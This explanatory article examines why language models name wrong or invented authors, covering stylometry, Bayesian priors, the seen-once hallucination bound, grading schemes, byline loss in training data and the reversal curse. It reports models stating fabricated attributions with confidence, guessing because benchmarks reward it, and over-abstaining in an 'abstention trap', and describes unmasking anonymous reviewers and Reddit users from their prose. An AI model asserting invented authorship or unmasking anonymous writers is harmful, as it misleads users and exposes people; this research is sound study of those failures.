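# Why AI models misstate who wrote a text, and how false attributions arise

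## What it takes to say who wrote a text

Authorship attribution is the task of naming the person who wrote a text. Scholars have long done this for unsigned pamphlets and disputed plays. People now also ask chatbots who wrote a paragraph, a scientific paper or a quotation on a poster. A chatbot will often reply with a single name and sound equally confident whether the name is right or wrong.

A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model processes huge numbers of web pages, books, papers and forum posts. Each prediction error leads to small changes in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, shaping how it answers and when it declines to answer (called abstention).

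Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can produce from its weights alone, and a closed-book test allows the model to use nothing else. According to *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), recall emerges from patterns of activity spread across the network, and no single parameter holds a fact.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Naming the wrong author is the same kind of error, but it may also give a real person credit or blame for a text they didn't write.

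### Four routes to a name

Suppose Ines Harrow publishes "Two Clocks", an essay about tide mills, in a small regional magazine. (Harrow, the essay and the other writers in this example are invented.) One sentence reads, "The miller keeps two clocks, one for the town and one for the tide, and he is late by both." A librarian pastes the surrounding paragraph into a chatbot and asks who wrote it.

The model may have learned to link the text to its byline. If the pretraining data included the magazine's web page, the paragraph and the name appeared close together, and the model had some pressure to learn the pairing. If only the magazine ever printed the essay, the link may be too weak to use. If a popular quotations site attributed the sentence about the clocks to Martin Dell, a far more famous writer on coasts, the model may have learned that pairing instead, in which case answering "Martin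 Dell" would accurately reproduce the site's error.

A model can identify Harrow by her style even if it has never processed the paragraph before. She likes short clauses and dry endings, and a model trained on two hundred of her signed columns might learn these habits. (Identifying an author from measurable writing habits is called stylometry.) In a real case, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a Joyce Carol Oates story published in September 2026, after the model's June knowledge cutoff. The model named Oates and cited dropped subjects, sentences opening with "For", and the pairing of that syntax with the story's subject matter. This explanation is also generated text and need not describe the computation that produced the name. But the story was new, so the model is unlikely to have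 got the answer from a remembered byline.

A model can also guess an author from the subject alone. Few people write about tide mills, so a model that cannot tell Harrow's prose from anyone else's can still give the name that appeared most often near tide mills in its training data. If Dell wrote the standard book on them, that name will be Dell. Desai and colleagues tried to measure how well a model can guess from the topic alone. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 new papers in computational linguistics and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. It named a co-author for 12% of the papers, compared with 76% when it had the full text and had to name the author.

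The chatbot can instead look the paragraph up using retrieval, in which a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and the model answers from them. A search for the exact sentence would find the magazine's page if the page is online and ranks above the quotations site. The model's weights don't need to contain any information about Harrow. The answer can still be wrong if the system chooses the wrong page or the model misreads the page.

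Any of these routes could produce the answer "Ines Harrow" or the answer "Martin Dell", so the name alone doesn't show which route the model took. Researchers narrow the possibilities by designing tests that rule out some routes. If a review's authorship was never public, the model has no byline to remember. If the model sees only a title, it has almost no style to work from. A model without search tools can't retrieve the answer. A claim that models can or cannot identify authors is hard to interpret without knowing which routes the test left open.

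### Questions that sound alike

The librarian gave the model a passage and asked who wrote it. "Who wrote 'Two Clocks'?" is a different task because it supplies only the title. A two-word title has no rhythm and hardly any argument to recognize, so the model must rely on a remembered pairing of title and author or guess from the subject. A model that recognized the paragraph purely by its style can't use that ability here. Conversely, the model may have seen Harrow's name beside the title in a dozen bibliographies without ever processing a line of the essay.

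A question such as "What has Ines Harrow written?" gives the model an author and requires it to generate the titles, and a plausible title is easy to compose. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title. All three titles and years were wrong, but each title sounds like something a researcher in Kalai's field might have written, which suggests that the models had learned something about the field but nothing about the dissertation.

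When a user asks whether Ines Harrow said a particular sentence, the question supplies both the name and the words. The model can answer yes if it remembers the two together, but a no is harder to justify because no document lists the things Harrow never said. The model can judge that the sentence sounds unlike her, or recall that someone else said it first. Failing to recall the sentence is only weak evidence that she didn't say it, since most of what anyone says never reaches the training data.

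A model can find a name familiar without being able to recognize that person's writing, and it can recognize the writing without finding the name familiar. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 for a familiarity rating for each of 565 Reddit usernames, meaning the model's own report of how well it knows a name, given separately from any attribution. They also tested whether the model could name each account from its real comments. For 219 accounts, it rated the username as familiar but failed to identify the comments. For 31, it identified the comments but did not rate the username as familiar. The two measures were still positively associated overall.

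The difficulty also depends on whether the model must recall the name unaided or recognize it among given options. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested recognition. Given a short list of candidate authors for an anonymized paper, language models chose correctly 42% of the time and human researchers 11%. The 42% doesn't predict how well the same models would do without a list, because even a random guess from a shortlist is sometimes right and the model doesn't have to recall the name.

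### Ways to get it wrong

A misattribution credits a real text to the wrong author, as when the chatbot credits Harrow's paragraph to Dell. In a fabricated attribution, the text or the author does not exist. The dissertation titles above are fabricated attributions because they attach invented words to a real person. Crediting the essay to "Eleanor Marsh, a historian of mills" would be another if no such historian had ever lived. These errors differ in who can contest them. Dell can protest that he never wrote about the clocks, and Kalai can produce the real dissertation, but nobody will object on behalf of an invented historian.

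With scientific papers, a model can also get the author list partly right. Suppose a paper has three authors and the model names the first correctly but gets the other two wrong. Marking the whole answer wrong seems harsh, but it can't be marked correct either. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, score such answers by dividing the number of wrong or missing names by the number of distinct names across both lists. Here two names are wrong and two are missing, out of five distinct names, so the error rate is 0.8. They describe the wrong names as fabricated, but they test only whether a name appears on the true list, so some may belong to real people who had nothing to do with the paper.

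A model can also make the opposite mistake and decline to name an author it could have named. The chatbot might tell the librarian that it has no information about the paragraph, then answer "Ines Harrow" when the librarian asks again. Whether a model gives an answer can depend more on the setting it runs in than on its weights. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 on the same 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and through a direct programming interface. The model gave no answer for 323 comments in Claude Code and for 14 through the direct interface. It was probably right not to answer for many of those 323, since it identifies well under half of such comments correctly. But an "I don't know" clearly isn't a reliable measure of what a model can produce.

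### Source memory in people and in models

People, too, often remember something but forget where it came from. Psychologists distinguish item memory (memory of the thing itself) from source memory (memory of where, when or how one learned it). *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of someone who remembers enjoying a dish and needs to recall which restaurant served it.

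The standard account comes from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*. As Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry of the same name, a memory typically doesn't include a record of its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's features. Vivid sights and sounds suggest that an event happened, while traces of deliberate mental effort suggest that it was imagined. These features overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so people usually infer the right source but sometimes get it wrong. They also use general knowledge to fill gaps. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who cannot recall where a statement appeared and settles on a left-wing newspaper because the statement fits that paper's politics. Such a guess is reasonable, but it fails when a newspaper prints something out of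 character.

Much of this also applies to language models. A model can continue a passage accurately and credit it to the wrong person. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as "often oblivious" to the sources of what they learned, and trace the problem to standard pretraining, which neglects attribution. Naming Dell for anything about tide mills is much the same guess as the one about the newspaper. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, drew the parallel directly and concluded that model memory preserves origins poorly. That evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one small model, and the experiment measured how well cues brought back words from a list without testing recall of where the words came from.

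The comparison fails in a more basic way, because source memory is memory of how someone learned something, and people usually don't need it to know who wrote a text. Most people who know that Jane Austen wrote *Emma* could not say where they learned it. They remember her name as a fact about the book. Similarly, a byline in the training data is text to predict, like the rest of the document. A model can therefore name the right author without retaining any trace of the document that supplied the name. It could also identify the document correctly and still name the wrong author, if the document was the quotations site.

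People also judge sources by what they remember of an experience, such as the look of a page or the sound of a voice, but a model never had that experience. Still, some information about a text's origin survives training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model on six similar datasets, one after another. Simple classifiers could then use the model's internal activity to tell early material from late material about 90% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model on fictitious biographies, with an identifier inserted in each document. The model could then cite the document behind an answer with reasonable success. Both experiments are small and artificial, but they suggest that models usually lack source labels because of how developers train them, not because weights can't hold that information.

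Tracking who said what within one conversation is a different task, because the words are in the model's input and need not be recalled from its weights. Models still make mistakes. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open-weight models word pairs in which either the user or the model had supplied the second word. The models always identified their own words correctly when asked about each pair immediately, but when they were asked only after a whole block of pairs, accuracy fell to 48% on their own words and was 66% on the user's. These were Gemma 3 and Llama models, well behind today's best systems, so the percentages may not apply to those systems.

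### Two results that seem to clash

The published error rates for authorship are hard to reconcile. Zhong and colleagues asked models who wrote papers with at most two citations and found error rates above 98%, while Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews. The reviews should have been harder, since a paper's byline is public and nobody had ever published who wrote the reviews. Willingness to guess does not explain the gap, because both teams' instructions pushed the models to give names even when unsure. However, Zhong and colleagues supplied a title and a year, and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all older than Fable 5.2. Desai and colleagues supplied the whole text of each review, and the reviewers worked in machine learning, a field whose members write a great deal online. Any explanation of false attributions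 has to show which of these differences matter, and why a public byline can be harder for a model to produce than a name that was never attached to the text.

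## Theory: why a model names someone when it does not know

Suppose the librarian's chatbot has no stored link between the paragraph about the two clocks and Ines Harrow. It could decline to answer, but it may well name Martin Dell instead. Part of the reason is that Dell is the most probable guess without that link, and a careful person who had to guess would name him too.

### Weak evidence and strong expectations

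Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation once some evidence is in. For authorship it reads:

P(author | passage) = P(passage | author) × P(author) ÷ P(passage)

The prior, P(author), is the probability that this person wrote the passage, judged before looking at the words. The likelihood, P(passage | author), is how probable these words are if this person is the author. P(passage) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare two of them, leaving the ratio of their priors multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

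In a made-up example, Dell is 200 times likelier than Harrow to have written any given passage about tides, but a particular passage fits Harrow's habits 20 times better than Dell's. Dividing 200 by 20 gives odds of 10 to 1 in favor of Dell, or a probability of about 91% if they are the only candidates. The two would tie if the passage fitted Harrow 200 times better, and Harrow would lead by 10 to 1 if it fitted her 2,000 times better.

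Naming Dell at 10 to 1 is reasonable. If the figures are right, Dell wrote ten of every eleven paragraphs with evidence like this, so a model that always names him is wrong only about 9% of the time. But it misattributes every such paragraph by Harrow, the less famous writer.

More text would strengthen the evidence for Harrow. If a second paragraph favoured her by 20 to 1 independently of the first, the two together would favour her by 400 to 1, and she would overtake Dell. But paragraphs by one writer are not independent, since a habit that appears in the first adds little evidence when it recurs in the second, so the evidence builds more slowly. Given only a title, a model that doesn't remember who wrote the work must rely almost entirely on its prior. That is probably one reason why Desai and colleagues got so many correct names from whole reviews, while Zhong and colleagues got so few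 from titles.

All this assumes that the model's prior is right, and there are two reasons to doubt that. First, the prior should be the chance that Dell wrote the passage the librarian is asking about, but training data reflects how often Dell's name occurs near the subject. A famous writer's name also occurs in reviews, interviews and other people's footnotes. Second, librarians don't ask about passages at random. They are more likely to ask when the byline is missing, which presumably happens more often to obscure writers than to famous ones.

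The closest evidence that language models behave this way comes from tasks unrelated to authorship. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 problems with a single correct answer. The models did much better when that answer was common in ordinary text, although this should have made no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely string of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. In one counting example, it answered 30 for both a string of 30 letters and a string of 29, and 30 is much more common in print. Answering "Dell" for Harrow looks like the same kind of error. But these models date from 2023, and Kalai and colleagues found that the later reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably, so the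 effect may well be smaller now.

A harder problem for the Bayesian account is that it fits almost any result. It can attribute a wrong famous name to a prior that was too strong, and a correct obscure name to evidence that was strong enough. To test the account, someone has to measure the prior separately, for instance by counting how often each name occurs in the training data. The account also has trouble explaining why a model would name "Eleanor Marsh, a historian of mills", who does not exist and so has no fame. Explaining that answer requires a theory of what models do with facts they have never encountered.

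### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from an idealized case in which every training document is true, contains at most one fact, and is drawn independently from the same source. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no one could work them out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, which came out in 1977. Nothing about the novel determines that year. By contrast, anyone who knows how numbers work can see that 572 is less than 120,523.

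The argument relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of a sample made up of items that appeared exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be one the sample lacks. If 200 out of 1,000 sampled facts appeared once, the next fact has about a one in five chance of being new. An item that appeared once only just got into the sample, so many similar items probably just missed it.

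Kalai and Vempala combine this with calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction. If a fifth of real text consists of facts absent from the training data, about a fifth of a calibrated model's output must also be statements absent from the training data. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so about a fifth of its statements will be false.

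In its simplest form, the result holds with at least 99% probability:

Hallucination rate ≥ seen-once share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model would make up about half of what it generates on the subject.

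The share of facts seen once estimates how much the training data left out, and the unavoidable errors concern the facts it left out, not those seen once. An ideal learner would remember everything it had seen once, so the theorem gives no reason for the model to miss Harrow's byline if it appeared a single time in the training data. A real network may still fail to retain a pairing after one exposure.

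The 2023 theorem covers text that a model generates unprompted, with no option to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added questions and abstentions in 2025, and did so by reducing the problem to a simpler one, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random but plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff (one divided by the number of possible errors), and invalid otherwise. A model that rarely generates falsehoods must give them low probability, so it will sort well. It follows that if the pile is impossible to sort well, a calibrated model cannot generate well either:

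Error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, is a mild form of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output clears the cutoff and how often real text does.

Adam Kalai's dissertation title is an example of a fact that a model can't tell from plausible errors by its wording. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001), and nothing in it distinguishes it as more genuine than the three titles that chatbots made up. ChatGPT's answer had the right university, while DeepSeek's had Harvard and Llama's had MIT. For arbitrary facts like this one, the reduction gives the seen-once bound again, this time for a model that is answering questions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday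 questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is no higher than about the seen-once share, so the lower bound can't be raised by much.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, trained on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the seen-once share went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A slope below one is unsurprising because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

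Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. This fits the theory, because the repeats deliberately worsen the model's calibration. In the two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition cut them by 8 to 10%. These figures are for text that the models generated freely. When the researchers asked for a particular person's details, late repetition left accuracy about the same. The repeats seem to steer a model towards subjects it has learned well, which doesn't help a librarian who has already chosen the subject.

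How much of this applies to authorship depends on what the librarian supplies. A title is about as arbitrary as a birthday, since anyone might have called an essay "Two Clocks". If one magazine printed the essay and nobody mentioned it again, its byline is the sort of fact the theorem covers. Imitation also explains the name Eleanor Marsh. Real text nearly always has a name where a byline belongs and hardly ever has "I don't know", so a model that imitates real text will put a name there, and it has learned what historians' names look like.

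A passage is less arbitrarily linked to its author than a title is, because writers have habits of style. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state the theorem's assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Style breaks that assumption. A model trained on two hundred of Harrow's columns should assign a higher probability to "Harrow wrote this paragraph" than to "Dell wrote this paragraph", even if neither claim has ever appeared in print. Fable 5.2 made a new pairing of this kind when it correctly attributed the Joyce Carol Oates story. The theorem therefore applies well to titles but only weakly to long passages. This partly explains how a public byline can be harder for a model to produce than a name that was never attached to the text.

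Kalai and Vempala pointed out that scientific papers fit the theorem badly, even when the question gives only a title. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes, so few papers should have a byline that occurs only once. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references. Yet false references are among the best-known hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept that the bound doesn't account for them and suggest that the cause may be the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data. As an example of a poor model, they describe one that predicts each word from only the two words before it. After "completely out of", it cannot predict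 whether "his mind" or "her mind" should follow, however much text it trains on. If they are right, the error rates that Zhong and colleagues found may depend more on how networks store names than on how rarely the names occur, although a link between citations and errors would fit either explanation.

Das and Srivastava prove, in the same framework, that any model that generates statements absent from its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They also prove that more data alone will not prevent this. A separate line of theory holds that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that result but prove that enough good training data can make hallucinations negligibly rare. There may not be enough data, though,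 about a byline that one magazine printed once.

### Why guessing pays

A program can avoid false statements by declining to answer whenever it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which answers "I don't know" to any other question. Post-training often moves an assistant some way in that direction, but they argue that it doesn't go further because of how developers grade their models' answers.

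Suppose a text on tide mills has many plausible writers, and the most likely, Dell, has only a 30% chance of being correct. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Naming Dell then earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would score higher even if the chance were only 0.3%. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, naming Dell earns 0.3 − (0.7 × 3) = −1.8 on average, so abstaining scores higher. With a penalty of L points, answering scores better than abstaining only when confidence exceeds L ÷ (1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

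Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour one that makes far more errors. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just ahead of o4-mini, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one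 in ten of the extra answers added to its score, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided errors.

The same team then tried a simple safeguard on four stronger models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The team scored the results by accuracy alone, and again with a penalty of one point per error. In the second case, the prompt stated the scoring rule in an equivalent form, as half credit for abstaining.

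| Model | Accuracy, without and with safeguard | Score with stated penalty, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if judging only by accuracy, but adopt it for all four if judging by the penalized score. Stating the stakes made the models more cautious, but not cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

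*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports an even weaker response to instructions. Frontier models explicitly warned of severe penalties for wrong answers typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Some penalties were as high as 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The paper concludes that caution has to come from training, and proposes scoring a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as a negative number.

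Those rewards are hard to get right. If a fixed reward for abstaining is in place from the start, training can fall into what *KARL* (2026) calls an "abstention trap". The training method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early on, many of these groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score highest and are reinforced. Once every response is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward, and learning stops before the model has found the answers it could have given. A chatbot in that state would abstain when the librarian asked, even if its weights could produce Harrow's name.

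*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a way around this for models that search the web. Before training, the developers estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly, and they set the reward for declining at one minus that chance. At 30%, declining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average, while at 80% answering earns more. They also penalize the model for declining too often. Milder rewards for declining may also be enough. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Other methods, such as *TIAR* (2026), teach models to abstain on unanswerable questions. Declining to name an author is a different skill because "Who wrote this?" nearly always has an answer, and the model has to detect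 that it doesn't know it, perhaps from internal signals of not knowing.

GPT-5-mini does not fit the grading argument well. It abstained on nearly two thirds of SimpleQA questions, even though OpenAI faced the same accuracy leaderboards as other developers. Marking schemes may encourage developers to favour guessing, but evidently don't force them to, and none of these experiments measures how much of any assistant's guessing the schemes caused. Pretrained models also produce false names before anyone has graded their answers.

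Penalizing wrong answers doesn't help Harrow either when the odds favor Dell by 10 to 1. A perfectly calibrated model is then 91% confident in Dell, which is above the 90% threshold for answering when the penalty is 9. Even with a sensible policy on abstention, the model would still credit her paragraph to him.

### From error rates to particular names

Nobody can use these arguments to predict whether a given model will credit "Two Clocks" to Dell, or how often it will make similar errors. The Bayesian calculation needs a prior and a likelihood for each candidate, and nobody has measured these for the writers a user might ask about. The seen-once bound is an average over a class of facts, so two models could have the same error rate and get entirely different authors wrong.

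The bound is also only a minimum, and post-training can lower it by making a model less well calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. If 20% of bylines appear only once in the training data and miscalibration is also 20 percentage points, the minimum falls to zero. Even calculating the share of bylines that appear once would require counting every byline in the training data, which the developers of leading models seldom publish.

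Miao and Kearns could count their facts because they had assembled the training data themselves. But the strength of the relationship varied so much with the model and the data that they gave up treating the bound as a formula for exact rates. Their facts were film credits and invented biographies, so the models did not have to recognize any author's prose.

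## Training experiments: how a text and its author's name are stored

Ines Harrow's magazine printed her name with "Two Clocks", but the software that turns web pages and books into training data isn't designed mainly to preserve bylines and may remove hers.

### What happens to a byline before training

Models process text as tokens (words and pieces of words) in sequences of a fixed length. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common way to fill these sequences, which is to join documents end to end and cut at equal intervals. A cut can fall between Harrow's byline and the paragraph about the clocks, and nothing carries over from one sequence to the next. In the paper's example, a cut separates a conference's name from its venue, so the model can't learn from that document where the conference takes place.

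Most of these cuts are avoidable. Ding and colleagues packed documents so that only those longer than a full sequence were cut, which required less than 0.01% more sequences. Models trained this way hallucinated up to 58.3% less when working from a supplied text. The team did not test bylines, though the same mechanism should affect them. Better packing still can't keep a book whole. At 8,192 tokens, the longest sequence length they tested, a 100,000-word novel fills about sixteen sequences, and only the first includes the title page. Their mathematical model suggests that a cut does little lasting damage if the missing information soon appears again. Cuts should therefore do less damage to an interview that keeps repeating its subject's name than to an essay that names its author once.

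Web pages also pass through software that extracts the main text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that two such tools produced documents at most half as long, on average, as those from a cruder method, mostly because they removed menus, standard notices and copyright statements. A copyright line is sometimes the only place a page names its author. *WCXB* (2026) measured how much wanted text such tools lose. The most complete one kept 75.6% of the required snippets, and a more conservative one missed half. Neither study counted bylines separately, so the share of bylines lost is unknown.

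The page's address often disappears too. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text, points out that reducing pages to plain text removes the address and, with it, the identity of the outlet. A model then has little basis for weighting the magazine that published Harrow above the quotations site that credits Martin Dell. Copying makes this worse. If twenty people paste her paragraph into forums without her name, the model repeatedly trains on the words without the byline.

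Sometimes a text circulates with the wrong name. Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote the famous sentence about defending to the death another person's right to speak. She used it in her 1906 book *The Friends of Voltaire* to summarize Voltaire's attitude, and posters and speeches have credited it to him ever since. Hall published the book as S. G. Tallentyre, so even the original title page doesn't give her real name. Better memory won't correct a model that answers "Voltaire", just as it won't correct one that learned Dell's name from the quotations site. The data also contains corrections by people who have checked the quotation, but the model has to favor them over a much more common pairing. The seen-once theorem doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that all training documents are true.

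### Learning a pairing in one direction

Even when the correct byline sits right beside the essay, the order matters. Next-token prediction breaks the probability of a document into a chain:

P(document) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

If the byline comes first, training teaches the model to predict Harrow's prose after her name, but not her name after her prose. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not A from B.

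In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one direction, such as from name to description, can also recall it in the other, as people usually can. They used GPT-4 to invent people with unique descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The name always came before the description for 30 of these people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences, meaning that they continued its training on this small set of new text, and asked it questions in both directions.

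| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A byline above an essay resembles the second row. The model could often describe a person from the name, but it never produced the name from the description, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Neither a larger dataset nor examples that described other people in both orders helped. Models could easily reverse the original sentence when it was in the prompt, so the problem lies in retrieving the fact from the weights.

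Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time. When asked for the child of each of those parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training data put the parent first, the child first, or both. GPT-4 might also have been declining to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without post-training showed the same gap.

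If the result carries over to bylines, Harrow is at a disadvantage. Her magazine prints her name above the essay, and a bibliography puts "Harrow, I." before the title. Quotation sites usually print the sentence first and the name underneath. The site that wrongly credits Dell would therefore train the model to predict a name from the sentence, as the librarian needs it to do, while the correct sources would train it in the other direction. The researchers did not test this with real bylines.

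The reversal curse affects famous writers less. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that a huge training set probably contains the most common facts in both orders, while a rare fact may appear only once, and so in only one order. A model has surely processed both "*Emma*, by Jane Austen" and "Jane Austen's *Emma*" many times.

### Putting the name in view

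Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, challenged the idea that models learn nothing about the reverse direction. They fine-tuned six chat models, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, on the same invented people. When the training text had put the name first, the models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% at supplying the name from the description. But when the question listed four names, they picked the right one 65% to 78% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The weights linked the name and the description, but the models couldn't use that link to recall the name unaided. For the same reason, models may be better at picking a text's author from a list than at recalling the name.

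Lin and colleagues suggest that models begin recall from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, and the fact began with a person's name in at least 70% of cases, even when the question gave a description and asked for the name. In Bayesian terms, training with the byline first teaches a model the likelihood, P(passage | author), but naming the author requires comparing that likelihood across everyone who might have written the passage. If the question lists four names, the model only has to compare four likelihoods, each in the direction it was trained on.

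The same habit can make a list of options harmful. When training had put the description first, the models scored 85% to 94% when supplying the name unaided, but only 22% to 31%, about chance, when choosing from four options. One model had learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names, including his, it stated that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work and chose Pendleton. It had never learned to go from either man's name to the music, so when it started from the names it had nothing to recall, and it produced a false attribution that read like a remembered fact.

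The librarian could therefore get a better or a worse answer by asking "Was it Harrow or Dell?" instead of "Who wrote this?", depending on how the training data presented the essay. Lin and colleagues found a similar dependence on sentence structure with a dataset of books and stories, and had little success removing it through training. A newer model that reasons at length might avoid the problem by listing its own candidates and checking each one, but these experiments didn't include such a model.

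### Training in both directions

Golovneva and colleagues tried to fix this by training models on each text twice, once in its normal order and once with the word order reversed but each name kept intact. If a sentence begins with "Cruise" and ends with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the reversed copy begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise", so the model must predict "Cruise" from the words that follow his name in the original.

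Training on reversed text works well for invented people. When a model with 7 billion weights had to supply the name after training with the name first, reversed text raised its accuracy from 0% to 89.7%, and reversing random chunks of up to 25 tokens raised it to 99.0%. The gains on real facts were much smaller. A model with 1.4 billion weights, pretrained with reversal, could name celebrities from their parents within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% after ordinary training with the same computing power. Because the model trained with reversal processed everything twice, it got through only half as much distinct text, and its average score on standard tests was 47.6 instead of 49.4.

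Another of their experiments is closer to the librarian's problem. They trained a model on reversed biographies of 100,000 invented people, then asked it to name a person from some or all of six details. It was correct 99.0% of the time with all six details, 87.8% with three, and 0.0% with only a birth date. The name comes after all the details in reversed text, so the model seems to tie it to their combination. A librarian who has only one paragraph of an essay is in much the same position as someone who has only the birth date.

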